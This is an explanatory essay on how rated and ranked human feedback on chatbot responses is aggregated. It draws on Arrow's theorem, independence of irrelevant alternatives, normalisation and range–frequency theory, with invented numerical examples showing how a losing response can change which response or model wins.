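# Rated and ranked human feedback on AI outputs: how the other responses shown can change the result

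## Rated ballots, ranked ballots and AI feedback data

Developers of chatbots and other AI systems use human judgement to compare models and to train them. A person, called a rater, reads a model's response to a prompt and records an opinion of it. Some projects ask raters to score each response. Others ask them to rank the responses from best to worst, or to pick the better of two. A rule then combines the judgements of many raters into a single result. Voting theorists have studied such rules since the eighteenth century, with candidates in place of responses, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

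In this invented example, three raters score three chatbot responses to a prompt asking for an explanation of why the sky is blue for a ten-year-old. Response A is correct and very short, Response B is correct and patient, and Response C is friendly but gets part of the physics wrong. Each rater scores each response from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the order that each rater's scores imply.

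| | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 80 | 75 | 30 | A, B, C |
| Rater 2 | 70 | 65 | 40 | A, B, C |
| Rater 3 | 20 | 90 | 60 | B, C, A |
| Mean | 56.7 | 76.7 | 43.3 | |
| Median | 70 | 75 | 40 | |

Converting scores to an order keeps only which responses each rater prefers to which others, so the scores can't be recovered from it. Raters 1 and 2 score A and B five points apart, while rater 3, who finds A far too curt for a child, scores them seventy points apart. Ranked ballots give these three preferences equal weight. They also omit the overall level of the scores, so the order A, B, C looks the same whether all three responses are excellent or all three are useless.

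Scores have their own weakness, which is that raters may use the numbers differently. The ballot doesn't show what rater 1 means by 80, or whether rater 3 would give 80 to a response of the same quality. Rankings mostly avoid this problem because "A is better than B" means much the same from everyone.

A *rated method* combines the scores or grades that each response received. The mean adds up the scores and divides by the number of raters. The median takes the middle score. An approval rule turns each score into a yes or a no and counts the yeses. All three put B first in this example; if 50 or more counts as approval, B has three approvals, A two and C one. A *ranked method* uses only the order in which each rater placed the responses. The simplest ranked method, majority voting on each pair, puts A first because the same two of the three raters prefer A to both B and C. Neither result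 is a mistake, because the methods differ on whether one strong preference can outweigh two mild ones. Ranked ballots don't record how strong a preference is, so a ranked method can't take that into account.

### Two conditions that share a name

A *comparison set* is the group of responses that a rater sees together when judging one prompt. C came last under every rated method above, but a losing option can still change which other option wins. Such an option is called a *spoiler*. *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (2024) defines a losing candidate as a spoiler if deleting that candidate from every ballot, and moving the candidates below up a place, changes the set of winners.

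*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) uses the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, as one of its examples. The city used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to their next choice. Bob Kiss won, although majorities of voters preferred Andy Montroll to Kiss and to each of the other candidates. The Republican, Kurt Wright, also lost, but his candidacy kept Montroll out of the final round.

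Voting theorists usually discuss such cases under *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), the requirement that the collective order of two options not depend on a third. The term covers two different conditions, which a small example can distinguish. Seven raters judge A, B and C, and the rule counts only first places. Four raters prefer A to B, and three prefer B to A.

Suppose first that all seven put C last, so that A leads B by four to three. Two of A's supporters then reread C and decide it is the best of the three, though they still prefer A to B. A now has two first places, B three and C two. B has overtaken A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The economist Kenneth Arrow's version of IIA, which keeps the set of options fixed, forbids this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), if every person's preference between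 two options is the same in two collections of ballots, the collective order of those two must also be the same.

B wins on the later ballots, but if C is removed from them, the two ballots that ranked C first now rank A first, and A beats B by four to three. This time the opinions are unchanged and only the set of options is different. *Independence of eliminated alternatives* rules out this kind of reversal by requiring that adding or removing an option leave the collective order of the others unchanged.

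Counting first places fails both conditions, which may be why people so easily confuse them, but independence of eliminated alternatives is the stronger of the two. Any rule that satisfies it also satisfies Arrow's IIA. Under such a rule, the order of A and B stays the same as the other options are removed one at a time, and once only A and B are left, their order can depend only on what the ballots record about them. But a rule can satisfy Arrow's IIA and fail the stronger condition. For example, a rule could copy rater 1's order whenever three responses are on the ballot and rater 2's whenever there are two. This rule satisfies Arrow's IIA within any fixed set of responses, but removing C will reverse the order of A and B if the two raters disagree about them.

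A rule can meet the milder demand that a winner remain a winner when other options drop out and still violate Arrow's IIA. Holliday and Pacuit construct such a rule, in which option A defeats option B only if every voter prefers A to B and there is a third option that A beats in a majority vote but B does not.

The literature blurs this distinction. Darlington (2017) defines IIA by recounting the votes after a loser drops out, and *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) similarly explains Arrow's result as meaning that removing a losing candidate may change the outcome. Arrow contributed to the confusion by illustrating his condition with a candidate who dies after the voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in such a case everybody's preferences would naturally stay the same while one candidate becomes unavailable. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused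 his condition with another, but Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman later disagreed. Holliday and Pacuit suggest that Arrow would have accepted a broader condition that compares elections with different lists of candidates and so covers both kinds of change.

Independence of eliminated alternatives is the condition that matters most for AI feedback, because raters don't all compare the same set of responses. For example, one rater judges responses A and B alongside C, and another judges only A and B.

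A candidate may be absent because it withdrew after the ballots were in or because it never appeared on them. Holliday and Pacuit treat these as different but formally connected situations, assuming that voters would rank the remaining candidates the same way in both. The corresponding assumption for scores is much stronger. Deleting the column for C from the table above leaves the means of A and B unchanged, but the same raters may give A and B different scores if they see a fresh set containing only those two.

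Whether they do depends on the scale they use. On an *absolute scale*, a response gets the same score whatever else is in the comparison set, while on a *relative scale* its score can change with the set. In an extreme case, a rater always gives 100 to the best response shown and 0 to the worst, and scores the rest in proportion. If all three raters in the table worked this way, B would average 91 with C present, A 67 and C 19. Without C, each rater would give 100 to one response and 0 to the other, and A would win by 67 to 33. Removing C would therefore change the winner from B to A, even though C came a distant last and the method only averages scores.

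### Arrow's theorem, and why scores fall outside it

Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, shows that when there are three or more options, no rule for combining individual orders into one collective order can meet all of five conditions, each of which looks modest on its own. The rule must work for any combination of individual orders. The collective order may contain ties but not cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective order must place it higher. No single person's preferences may always prevail. Finally, the rule must satisfy IIA in the fixed-set sense.

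Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting on pairs satisfies IIA because the result for each pair depends only on the raters' preferences between those two responses, but here it produces a cycle instead of a collective order. A method that always produces an order has to give up some other property, in practice IIA. According to *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025), no ranked voting method in actual use satisfies IIA.

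The theorem covers ranked methods because Arrow allowed only rankings as input. He deliberately left out strength of preference because adding one person's utility to another's seemed to him to make no sense. In his framework, a rater who scores two responses 80 and 75 and one who scores them 80 and 10 submit identical ballots, since both rank the first response higher. The mean uses the scores themselves and treats the two raters differently, so the theorem does not cover it.

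The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates Arrow's conditions for grades and shows that the median, with an odd number of raters, satisfies all of them. In a 2012 interview, Arrow described voters who call candidates good or bad instead of ranking them, and accepted that his theorem did not cover this possibility. Later theorems limit how far grades can avoid Arrow's result when scores from different people are not comparable.

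But the restated condition limits only how scores are combined, not how raters choose them. It applies when each rater's scores for A and B are the same in two collections of ballots. If adding C leads raters to change those scores, the condition no longer applies, and the order of A and B by mean score can reverse without violating it.

Even the milder demand about winners, which independence of eliminated alternatives implies, has its own impossibility result, with a much shorter proof. Holliday and Pacuit show that no voting method can let the majority decide between two options and also keep every winner winning when other options drop out. If a rule picks A in the example of the three circular orders, A must lose to C once B is removed, because a majority prefers C to A. The same argument rules out picking B or C.

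The mean avoids this by not following the majority on pairs. In the opening table, B stays ahead of A after C is deleted, even though two in three raters prefer A. This is a real drawback, and raters can remove it unintentionally. If everyone gives 100 to the response they prefer and 0 to the other, the mean becomes a majority vote and the impossibility applies again.

### From judgements to a leaderboard or a reward model

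To collect human feedback, a developer or research group gathers prompts from real users or from people it pays to write them. One or more models answer each prompt. The project then selects some of the answers as a comparison set, often two and sometimes four or more, and a rater scores them, ranks them or picks a favourite.

For a leaderboard, which ranks models by quality, the organisers group these judgements by model and combine them across prompts. They may average the scores or estimate each model's strength from how often it wins, commonly with the Bradley–Terry model. The options here are models, each represented by a different response on each prompt.

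In training, the options are the responses. Developers fit a *reward model*, which takes in a prompt and a response and predicts how good human raters would find the response. Its training data are often pairs in which raters preferred one response to the other. Where raters gave scores, developers can convert them into pairs or train on the numbers. They then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model predicts higher ratings for its responses. If a third response has reversed the order of two others, the reversed pair looks like any other preference in the training data.

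An election normally gives every voter the same list of candidates, but AI feedback projects seldom use *complete ballots*, in which every rater judges every response under comparison. A model can produce any number of responses to one prompt, rating takes time and money, and new models appear after the raters have finished with the old ones. Organisers therefore sample the responses, and different raters see different sets. One model's average may come largely from scores given beside weak rivals, and another's from scores given beside strong ones.

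When a leaderboard retires a model, its organisers can either hide the model's row and leave the other totals alone, or delete all judgements of the model and recompute. Hiding the row cannot change the order of the remaining models, but recomputing can change it under many ranked methods. With raw average scores, neither choice affects the other models' scores, but neither removes any influence the retired model's responses had on raters at the time.

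Not every such influence is necessarily a fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerry Mackie objected that "irrelevant" is a loaded word, since Ralph Nader was on the ballot in the 2000 United States presidential election and was relevant to the people voting. A third chatbot response can be relevant more directly, by helping the rater judge another response. If C gives the correct date of a battle and the rater then notices that B has it wrong, a lower score for B is an improvement. If C is merely bad and makes B look better, the rater has learned nothing about B, and the change in B's score reflects which responses the project happened to sample. Both cases can produce identical numbers in a dataset.

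Under what conditions, then, does a third response change the order of two others?

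## Which changes of scale let a losing response alter the result

When scores are averaged, a third response can reverse the order of two others only if it changes the gap between their scores, and changes that gap more for some raters than for others. Many changes of scale don't do this. For example, a rater who marks everything ten points lower after reading an outstanding response is using a relative scale, but the order of the averages stays the same.

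A small model shows why. Let uᵢ(x) stand for rater i's opinion of response x, measured on a private scale that never changes. When the rater judges x as part of comparison set S, the score on the ballot is

aᵢ(S) + bᵢ(S) × uᵢ(x),

where bᵢ(S) is positive. The number aᵢ(S) is a *shift*, which adds the same amount to all of the rater's scores. The number bᵢ(S) is a *stretch*, which multiplies the gaps between them. A rater with an absolute scale uses the same shift and the same stretch in every comparison set. The model covers changes of scale only. If C helps the rater spot a mistake in B, the rater's opinion of B changes too, and uᵢ(B) with it.

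Suppose the ballots are complete, so that every rater scores both x and y. The total for x minus the total for y is

Σ bᵢ(S) × [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)],

where Σ means adding up over the raters. Each rater's shift appears in both totals, so the subtraction removes it. (On incomplete ballots, a rater who scores only x leaves a shift behind in x's total.) Dividing by the number of raters gives the difference between the two means.

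The order of x and y can reverse only if raters disagree about which is better and their stretches change by different factors. If every rater prefers x to y, each term in the sum is positive, so the sum stays positive however the stretches change. When all the stretches change by the same factor, the sum is multiplied by that factor and keeps its sign.

Close results are also easier to reverse. If the stretched gaps of the raters who prefer x add up to 1.5 times those of the raters who prefer y, then y overtakes x only if the stretches on y's side grow, on average, more than 1.5 times as much as those on x's side, with wide-gap raters counting more in the average. In a large group of raters, haphazard changes of stretch tend to cancel out because they affect both sides about equally. A third response can therefore affect the result more when it mainly changes the scales of one side.

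### A losing response that changes the winner

In this invented example, three raters have the following opinions of three responses.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Total | 140 | 180 | 0 |

If the raters report these numbers as they are, B beats A by 180 to 140 whether or not C is in the set. But if each rater stretches the scores so that the worst response shown gets 0 and the best gets 1, A beats B by 2 to 1 when only those two are shown. Raters 1 and 2 score A at 1 and B at 0, and rater 3 does the opposite. Rater 1's ten-point gap between A and B now counts as much as rater 3's sixty-point gap.

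When C joins the set, it gets the 0 on every ballot. Raters 1 and 2 now give 1 to A and 0.83 to B, while rater 3 gives 1 to B and 0.25 to A. B wins by 2.67 to 2.25, so C is a spoiler even though all three raters put it last.

Adding C reverses the result because it reduces the stretch more for raters 1 and 2, who prefer A, than for rater 3, who prefers B. C widens the range of opinions from 10 to 60 for raters 1 and 2, which divides their stretch by six. For rater 3, the range grows only from 60 to 80, so the stretch falls by a quarter. The stretch on A's side therefore falls by a factor 4.5 times as large as the one on B's side, which outweighs A's initial two-to-one advantage.

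C can have this effect without being worthless. If all three raters give it the same value, B overtakes A whenever that value is below 40. If the shared value is between 40 and 50, A still leads, but by less. If it is between 50 and 60, C falls inside every rater's existing range, so the stretches don't change. A very good response can also reverse the pair. If everyone values C at 100, C wins, but B now finishes ahead of A by 0.75 to 0.4. This reversal doesn't matter in a contest with one winner, but it changes a leaderboard that lists every model in order.

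### Medians and approval counts

If a rater shifts the scores of two responses by the same amount, the difference between their mean scores stays the same, but the order of their medians can reverse. For example, if one of three raters lowers the scores of both A and B by four points, perhaps after seeing a much better response, the response with the higher median can change.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Median | Mean |
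|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| B before | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.67 |
| A after | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3.67 |
| B after | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 3.33 |

Rater 2 still prefers A by one point, and A's mean is still a third of a point higher. But the middle scores, which used to come from rater 2, now come from rater 1, who prefers B. The median therefore favors B instead of A, although no rater changed their opinion or the stretch of their scale.

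If an odd number of raters all change their scales in the same way, and higher scores stay higher, the response with the higher median keeps its lead because each response's middle score stays in the middle. An uneven change can still reverse the order of the means. In the spoiler example, suppose all three raters start avoiding the ends of the scale, so that 20 becomes 48 and 80 becomes 65, while 50 and 60 stay the same. B led A by 180 to 140 in total before the change, but A now leads by 168 to 165. A's median is 60 and B's is 50 both before and after.

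Although this scale is bent, the shift-and-stretch model can still describe its effect on any two responses. A change that keeps their order moves both scores by some amount and multiplies the gap between them by some positive number, which is what a shift and a stretch do. The bend left raters 1 and 2 with a gap of 10 and reduced rater 3's gap from 60 to 17. Everyone changed scale in the same way, but the gaps changed by different factors because the raters had placed A and B at different points on the scale.

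A rater approves of a response if their opinion of it reaches some threshold. If that threshold is fixed, adding a third response doesn't affect the approval counts of the other two. But suppose each rater approves of anything better than the average of the responses shown. In the spoiler example without C, raters 1 and 2 approve only of A and rater 3 approves only of B, so A wins by 2 to 1. Adding C lowers the averages enough that raters 1 and 2 also approve of B. Rater 3 still doesn't approve of A, so B wins by 3 to 2.

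The same thing can happen when raters give scores and an analyst counts every score of 50 or more as approval. In the model, a rater then approves of x if uᵢ(x) is at least (50 − aᵢ(S)) / bᵢ(S), so either a shift or a stretch can move the threshold. Even a shift that all raters share can change the winner. The original opinions give B three approvals and A two. If every rater marks five points lower, B loses two approvals and A loses none, so A wins two to one. Neither the means nor the medians would change order.

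Unanimity also limits how much the result can change here. If every rater prefers A to B, anyone who approves of B also approves of A, so B can tie with A but cannot get more approvals.

### Normalisation puts a new stretch in place of the old one

An analyst who suspects that raters use the scale differently may rescale each rater's scores. To normalise them to a 0–1 range, the analyst subtracts the rater's lowest score in the set from each score, then divides by the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, points out that the result doesn't depend on how the rater shifted or stretched the scale. If rater 1 had reported 6, 5 and 0, or 80, 75 and 50, the normalised scores would still be 1, 0.83 and 0.

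Normalisation therefore removes aᵢ(S) and bᵢ(S) completely, but it replaces them with another stretch, equal to 1 divided by the range of the rater's opinions over the comparison set. That range depends on which other responses are in the set. Three raters with absolute scales would report totals of 180 for B and 140 for A, whether or not C is present. After normalisation, A would win by 2 to 1 without C and lose by 2.67 to 2.25 with C, so it is the analyst's normalisation that makes C a spoiler.

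Baccelli also points out that when an analyst adds up 0–1 scores, the order of x and y depends only on each rater's original scores for x and y and the width of each rater's range. A third response can affect the order only by widening a rater's range, so one that falls inside every rater's range has no effect.

Standard scores can let a losing response alter the result. To compute them, the analyst subtracts each rater's mean from that rater's scores and divides by the rater's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the mean. With only two responses, every rater who scores them differently gives one a standard score of 1 and the other −1, so adding up standard scores amounts to a majority vote. In the spoiler example, A beats B by 1 to −1 without C, but B leads by 2.39 to 1.39 when C is included.

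Every response affects the standard deviation, so even one within every rater's range can change the result. Suppose that eight raters prefer A to B and seven prefer B to A. The eight think C is as bad as B, and the seven place it halfway between A and B. On a 0–1 range, A leads B by 8 to 7 with or without C. On standard scores, A wins when C is absent, but B wins by 2.92 to 2.74 when C is present. With C included, the scores of A's supporters have a slightly larger standard deviation than those of B's supporters, so their preference counts for slightly less, which is enough to reverse a close vote.

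Under both kinds of normalisation, a one-point difference can also decide whether a rater has full influence or none. A rater who sees only A and B and scores A one point higher has the same influence as a rater who scores A ninety points higher. If a rater gives both the same score, the range and standard deviation are zero, so the formula is undefined. The usual fix is to give all of that rater's responses the same constant score, which removes the rater's influence on the decision.

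### When voters are told to stretch

Some voting systems ask voters to stretch their own scores to fill the scale. STAR voting ("score then automatic runoff") lets voters give each candidate from zero to five stars. The two candidates with the most stars go into a runoff, where each ballot counts as one vote for the finalist with more stars on it. According to *Is scoring subjective?*, a page by STAR Voting's campaigners, voters should give their favourite five stars and their last choice zero or a blank. The campaigners contrast this with rating a film or a restaurant, because a STAR ballot shows a voter's support "relative to the other options". They have written the instructions into the text of their ballot initiative.

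These instructions have voters use a relative scale. If the three raters in the spoiler example follow them and round to whole stars, A leads B by 10 to 5 in total stars without C, but trails by 11 to 13 with C. A still wins both times, because A and B are the finalists and two of the three raters prefer A. The runoff counts only which finalist each rater scored higher, so stretching the scale doesn't affect it.

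But the stretch can affect which candidates reach the runoff. Suppose thirteen voters each value their favourite at 100, their second choice at 76, their third at 60 and C at 0.

| Voters | Stars for A, B and D without C | Stars for A, B and D with C |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 5, 2, 0 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Six | 0, 2, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| One | 2, 5, 0 | 4, 5, 3 |
| Total | 32, 29, 30 | 52, 53, 51 |

Without C, A and D reach the runoff, and A wins by seven votes to six. With C on the ballot, B finishes first in the scoring round and beats A in the runoff, also by seven to six. B is a compromise that nobody dislikes much, but voters score it that way only when they have something worse to compare it with.

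Campaigners for STAR voting say voters may leave the top or bottom of the scale unused, and treat this as a sign of a weaker preference. They also cite modelling studies in which voters' ballots were most effective when they used the whole scale. A voter who wants to influence an election therefore has a reason to stretch their scores across the whole scale, even without instructions. Someone paid to judge chatbot responses has no candidate to promote, so they may have less of this motive, or none.

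### Why scores alone do not escape Arrow's theorem

The spoiler example gave the raters' opinions, so readers could see how the 0–1 scale altered the result. Real ballots contain only the scores, and nobody can check whether one rater's 60 and 50 express the same opinions as another's 90 and 10. Social choice theorists have therefore asked what a rule could achieve if it had to give the same result however each person shifted and stretched their scores.

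In his 1970 book on collective choice, the economist Amartya Sen considered rules that use the gaps between one person's scores but don't compare scores between people. His theorem 8*2 shows that, with three or more options, no such rule can meet the score versions of Arrow's conditions. One of these conditions, IIA, requires the order of two options to depend only on their own scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, avoiding this result also requires scores to be comparable between people.

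*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a short argument for this, using the same fact about two responses as the bent scale above. If a rater scores A at 60 and B at 50, multiplying both scores by 8 and subtracting 390 turns them into 90 and 10. A suitable shift and stretch will turn any two different scores into any other two in the same order. If the result must not depend on any rater's shift or stretch, or on scores for other responses, then 60 and 50 must have the same effect as 90 and 10. Only the order of the two scores can then affect the result, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

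A third score would help. If the same rater gives C a 0, the gap between A and B is one sixth of the gap between A and C, and any shift and stretch of the scores leaves that ratio unchanged. Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that the extra information in a person's scores lies in such ratios. They always involve at least three options, so IIA rules out using them.

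The mean avoids Sen's impossibility only by assuming that a point is worth the same on everybody's ballot. In the model, each rater may have a private shift, but all raters must share one stretch. Roberts reports a 1977 result by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers that if only the gaps between scores can be compared across people, the only rules that satisfy the other conditions add up the scores, possibly with more weight for some people than for others. If the rule must also treat everyone alike, only the plain sum remains, apart from some freedom in how to break ties.

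Using a median assumes instead that a score of 70 means the same level of approval for everyone, even if the step from 70 to 80 doesn't mean the same as the step from 20 to 30. Roberts showed in 1980 that when only levels are comparable, the collective result must follow a single score for each option, picked either by whose score it is or by its place in the order from highest to lowest. Blackorby and Bossert state a version for rules that treat everyone alike and don't jump when scores change slightly. Such a rule must always use the score at the same position, for example the lowest, the highest or the middle one. Choosing between a mean and a median is therefore partly a guess about how raters' scores can be compared.

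Baccelli describes a less familiar possibility. Suppose that raters agree on what counts as zero and give only positive scores, but each stretches the scale by their own factor. If responses are ranked by the product of their scores, no stretch can change the order, because it multiplies the products for A and B by the same amount. In the spoiler example, with C left out, the product is 72,000 for A and 200,000 for B, and doubling rater 1's scores doubles both. This rule meets Arrow's conditions for scores without assuming that people share a unit. But shifts, which cancel when scores are added, can change the order of the products. If raters 1 and 2 each score both responses 45 points lower, the product is 4,500 for A and 2,000 for B, so A now leads, although B is still 40 points ahead in the ordinary totals.

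### The case for normalising anyway

A project that can't assume its raters share a stretch could give up IIA instead. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) is the best-known defence of this choice. Its rule, also called relative utilitarianism, normalises each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. The abstract opens with a quoted argument that comparing the strength of two people's preferences between x and y requires knowing how both people view other options. If so, any rule that takes account of strength must violate IIA. Arrow came to hold a similar view. Baccelli quotes him as writing in 1967 that irrelevant alternatives "may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons".

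By this argument, including C can make the result more reliable. With only A and B, normalised scores can't distinguish a mild preference from a strong one. C gives all three raters a low point to measure from. Raters 1 and 2 place A above B by only a sixth of the distance between their best and worst responses, while rater 3 places B above A by three quarters of it. If C is equally worthless to everyone, B's win with C present rests on better information than A's win without it, and is the result to trust. But the 0–1 scores can't show whether C is equally worthless to everyone, since they would look the same if rater 3 thought C was merely dull and raters 1 and 2 thought it was dangerous.

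Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, make the case with a starker example, taken from David Pearce. Someone must choose between outcomes x and y for five children. Four of them would get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, so they prefer x. The fifth has a fatal illness, which y would cure and x would not. x wins a vote by four to one, and it also wins if scores are normalised over x and y alone. If the comparison also includes outcomes in which one of the other four children dies, the extra toy is worth almost nothing to those four by comparison, while the difference between x and y is enormous for the fifth. The added outcomes can help in this way even if nobody can choose them.

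Dhillon and Mertens keep a weaker form of IIA. The main change is that the collective order may depend on how strong people's preferences are. They define strength of preference through lotteries. If rater 1 is indifferent between receiving B for certain and a lottery with a five-in-six chance of A and a one-in-six chance of C, then B scores about 0.83 on a scale where A is 1 and C is 0.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, use closely related conditions and specify which options still count as irrelevant. An option is redundant if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the remaining options, though the lottery may differ from person to person. A response inside everybody's range is redundant, but C in the spoiler example isn't, because no lottery between A and B is as bad as C. A change of opinion about redundant options must not alter how much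 weight one person's preferences have against another's. Together with a Pareto condition, equal treatment, and a condition that the balance between two people not depend on anybody else's preferences, this requirement leads to relative utilitarianism.

Their proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo find this reasonable for public policy, since there are probably more possible income tax codes than US citizens. There are even more possible chatbot responses, but a leaderboard with a few dozen models and thousands of raters would have far too few options.

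How far these theorems support normalising AI ratings depends on which options set the 0 and the 1. Peitler and Schlag distinguish between normalising each person's scores over the options currently available, which they call the menu, and normalising over all possible options. Under the menu version, opinions about options off the menu have no influence, but removing an option from the menu can reverse the order of those that remain. Under the other version, removing an option does not change the order of the others, but opinions about unavailable options affect the result.

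Peitler and Schlag note that Dhillon and Mertens's rule is the version that uses all possible options. An analyst who normalises scores within each comparison set is using the menu version, which Dhillon and Mertens's theorem doesn't justify. Peitler and Schlag's separate theorem for the menu version guarantees the same result only when the removed option is redundant. Removing C would still change the winner. The theorems also apply only to scores that come from choices between lotteries, not to numbers that a rater picks on a slider from 0 to 100.

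Yves Sprumont proposed normalising over the options that the collective decision-maker considers relevant. Peitler and Schlag object that, without further limits, the decision-maker could justify almost any result by picking a suitable set. The same objection applies to anyone who chooses comparison sets for chatbot ratings and then normalises within them. In the spoiler example, adding a response that everyone values at 45 keeps A ahead, but adding one that everyone values at 30 puts B ahead.

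Supporters of relative utilitarianism disagree about whether it avoids comparisons between people. Dhillon and Mertens presented their theorem as proof that collective choice doesn't require such comparisons. Baccelli thinks this is true only in a narrow sense. The rule doesn't require assuming that one person's unit equals another's, but it does require comparing one person's gap, as a fraction of that person's range, with the corresponding fraction for someone else. On his account, relaxing IIA allows such comparisons.

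Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, accept that the rule compares people and defend the comparison as a moral judgement. They acknowledge that it treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if people's capacities differ. For chatbot ratings, this means assuming that the distance between the best and worst responses shown matters equally to every rater. The assumption is reasonable if raters differ mainly in habit, with some using the whole scale and others staying between 40 and 60. But a rater may stay between 40 and 60 because they found the responses about equally good, and normalising then turns a slight preference into a strong one. The scores are identical in both cases, so the analyst can't tell them apart without knowing something about how raters choose their numbers.

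## How raters adjust their scale to what they are shown

Since the 1940s, psychologists have asked people to put numbers on weights, dot patterns, salaries and much else, and the number an item receives usually depends on the other items in the set. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed an explanation called *range–frequency theory* in the 1960s, originally to understand happiness. In this theory, a rater judges an item partly by how far it lies between the lowest and highest items, and partly by how many of the others it beats. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes the judgement J as a weighted average:

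J = wR + (1 − w)F.

R is the item's position in the range, from 0 for the lowest item to 1 for the highest. F is the share of the other items that rank below it. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. The rater then converts J to the form's scale, so 0.5 becomes 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose w is 0.5 and a rater sees an item worth 60 in two different sets.

| Items in the set | R for 60 | F for 60 | J for 60 |
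|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 60, 100 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 20, 60, 80, 90, 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Both sets have the same endpoints, so 60 is halfway up the range in each. But 60 is higher than three of the four other items in the first row and only one in the second, so its rating is a quarter of the scale lower in the second.

Parducci lists ten comparisons between sets of mostly low items and sets of mostly high ones, using money, squares, dots, sweet drinks, numbers and photographs of faces. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters scored an item near the middle between 0.11 and 0.42 higher when most of the other items were low.

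### Shifts, stretches and bends

A rater with w = 1 uses only the range, mentally normalising scores to run from 0 to 1 as an analyst would. A wider range therefore brings the scores closer together. If the lowest item falls from 20 to 0 while the highest stays at 100, the gap between the scores of items worth 60 and 70 shrinks from 0.125 to 0.1. The score of the item worth 60 also rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because moving one endpoint changes the shift as well as the stretch. Moving both endpoints up by the same amount changes only the shift, which lowers every score equally.

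In *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023) tested these effects by asking people to rate, from 1 to 7, how happy they would be with each salary on a list of 19 paid for the same job. Thirteen salaries between $42,000 and $50,000 appeared on all four versions of the list, always at the same ranks. The lowest salary was either $26,000 or $40,000, and the highest was either $52,000 or $70,000. Among the 500 people in the main analysis, ratings of the shared salaries rose most steeply on the list with the narrowest range and least steeply on the one with the widest. Average ratings from one list, plotted against those from another, fell close to a straight line, as they would if changing the list had only shifted and stretched the ratings.

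The shared salaries were fairly evenly spaced, which helps produce a straight line. When w is below 1, moving an endpoint rescales the part of each gap that comes from the range but not the part that comes from rank, so the line would bend if the items were unevenly spaced.

Changing the items between the endpoints bends the rating curve more directly. In another experiment, Birnbaum and Rouvere used two lists of 22 salaries, both running from $40,000 to $52,000, with seven salaries in common and the rest bunched in different places. Ratings rose faster wherever the salaries were bunched, so the curves for the two lists crossed twice, near $44,000 and $48,000. If changing the list had only shifted and stretched the ratings, the curves could have crossed at most once. People also rated $46,000 higher on the list where it was fourteenth from the bottom than on the one where it was ninth. The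 list where it was fourteenth had the higher average salary, so people can't simply have been comparing each salary with the average.

In the spoiler example from the previous section, raters 1 and 2 valued A at 60 and B at 50, rater 3 valued A at 20 and B at 80, and everyone valued C at 0. If all three raters follow the formula with w = 0.5, A beats B by 2.38 to 2.33 when the set is A, B and C. If a response D that everyone values at 40 is added, it lies inside every rater's range, so it wouldn't change the other responses' scores if those depended only on the range. But for raters 1 and 2, B now beats two of the three other responses instead of one of two, and its score rises from 0.67 to 0.75. For rater 3, D comes between A and B, and A's score drops from 0.38 to 0.29. B therefore wins by 2.50 to 2.29. D finishes third with 1.58, so it is a spoiler even though no rater considers it the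 best or worst response.

At w = 0, a rater's scores depend only on how the rater ranks the responses. Averaging them is then a ranked method, so Arrow's theorem applies even though raters give numerical scores. Birnbaum and Rouvere put the usual estimate of w at about 0.5, so by this account rank determines roughly half of a typical rater's scoring.

### What raters bring with them

For two responses, the formula predicts the top score for the better one and the bottom score for the other, however good they both are. Real raters are less extreme, because they also remember things they saw before the experiment. In the study with 22 salaries, the formula predicted average ratings from 1 to 7, but the averages ran only from 1.6 to 5.6. Birnbaum and Rouvere think people were saving the ends of the scale for salaries that weren't on the list.

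Of the 325 participants, 57 ignored the list almost entirely and gave every salary the same rating, including 34 who rated them all 1 and 14 who rated them all 7. Some of those who chose 1 said nobody could live on so little, while some who chose 7 found every salary unbelievably high. Full-time workers who earned more than $52,000 gave the listed salaries lower ratings than those who earned less.

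Familiarity may therefore make a scale more stable. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) cites an experiment by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron in which changing the range affected only the ratings of unfamiliar items. Someone who has read thousands of chatbot responses may similarly have a firm idea of what deserves 80, whereas a newcomer has to rely mostly on the set on the screen. But two experienced raters can still have different scales, as the high and low earners did.

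The surrounding items can strongly affect ratings even on a fine scale. Parducci found that their effect shrinks as the number of available ratings grows, but increases with the number of different items. *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment* (Mellers and Birnbaum, 1982) reports an experiment with eleven dot patterns in which the effect was still large on a scale from 1 to 100.

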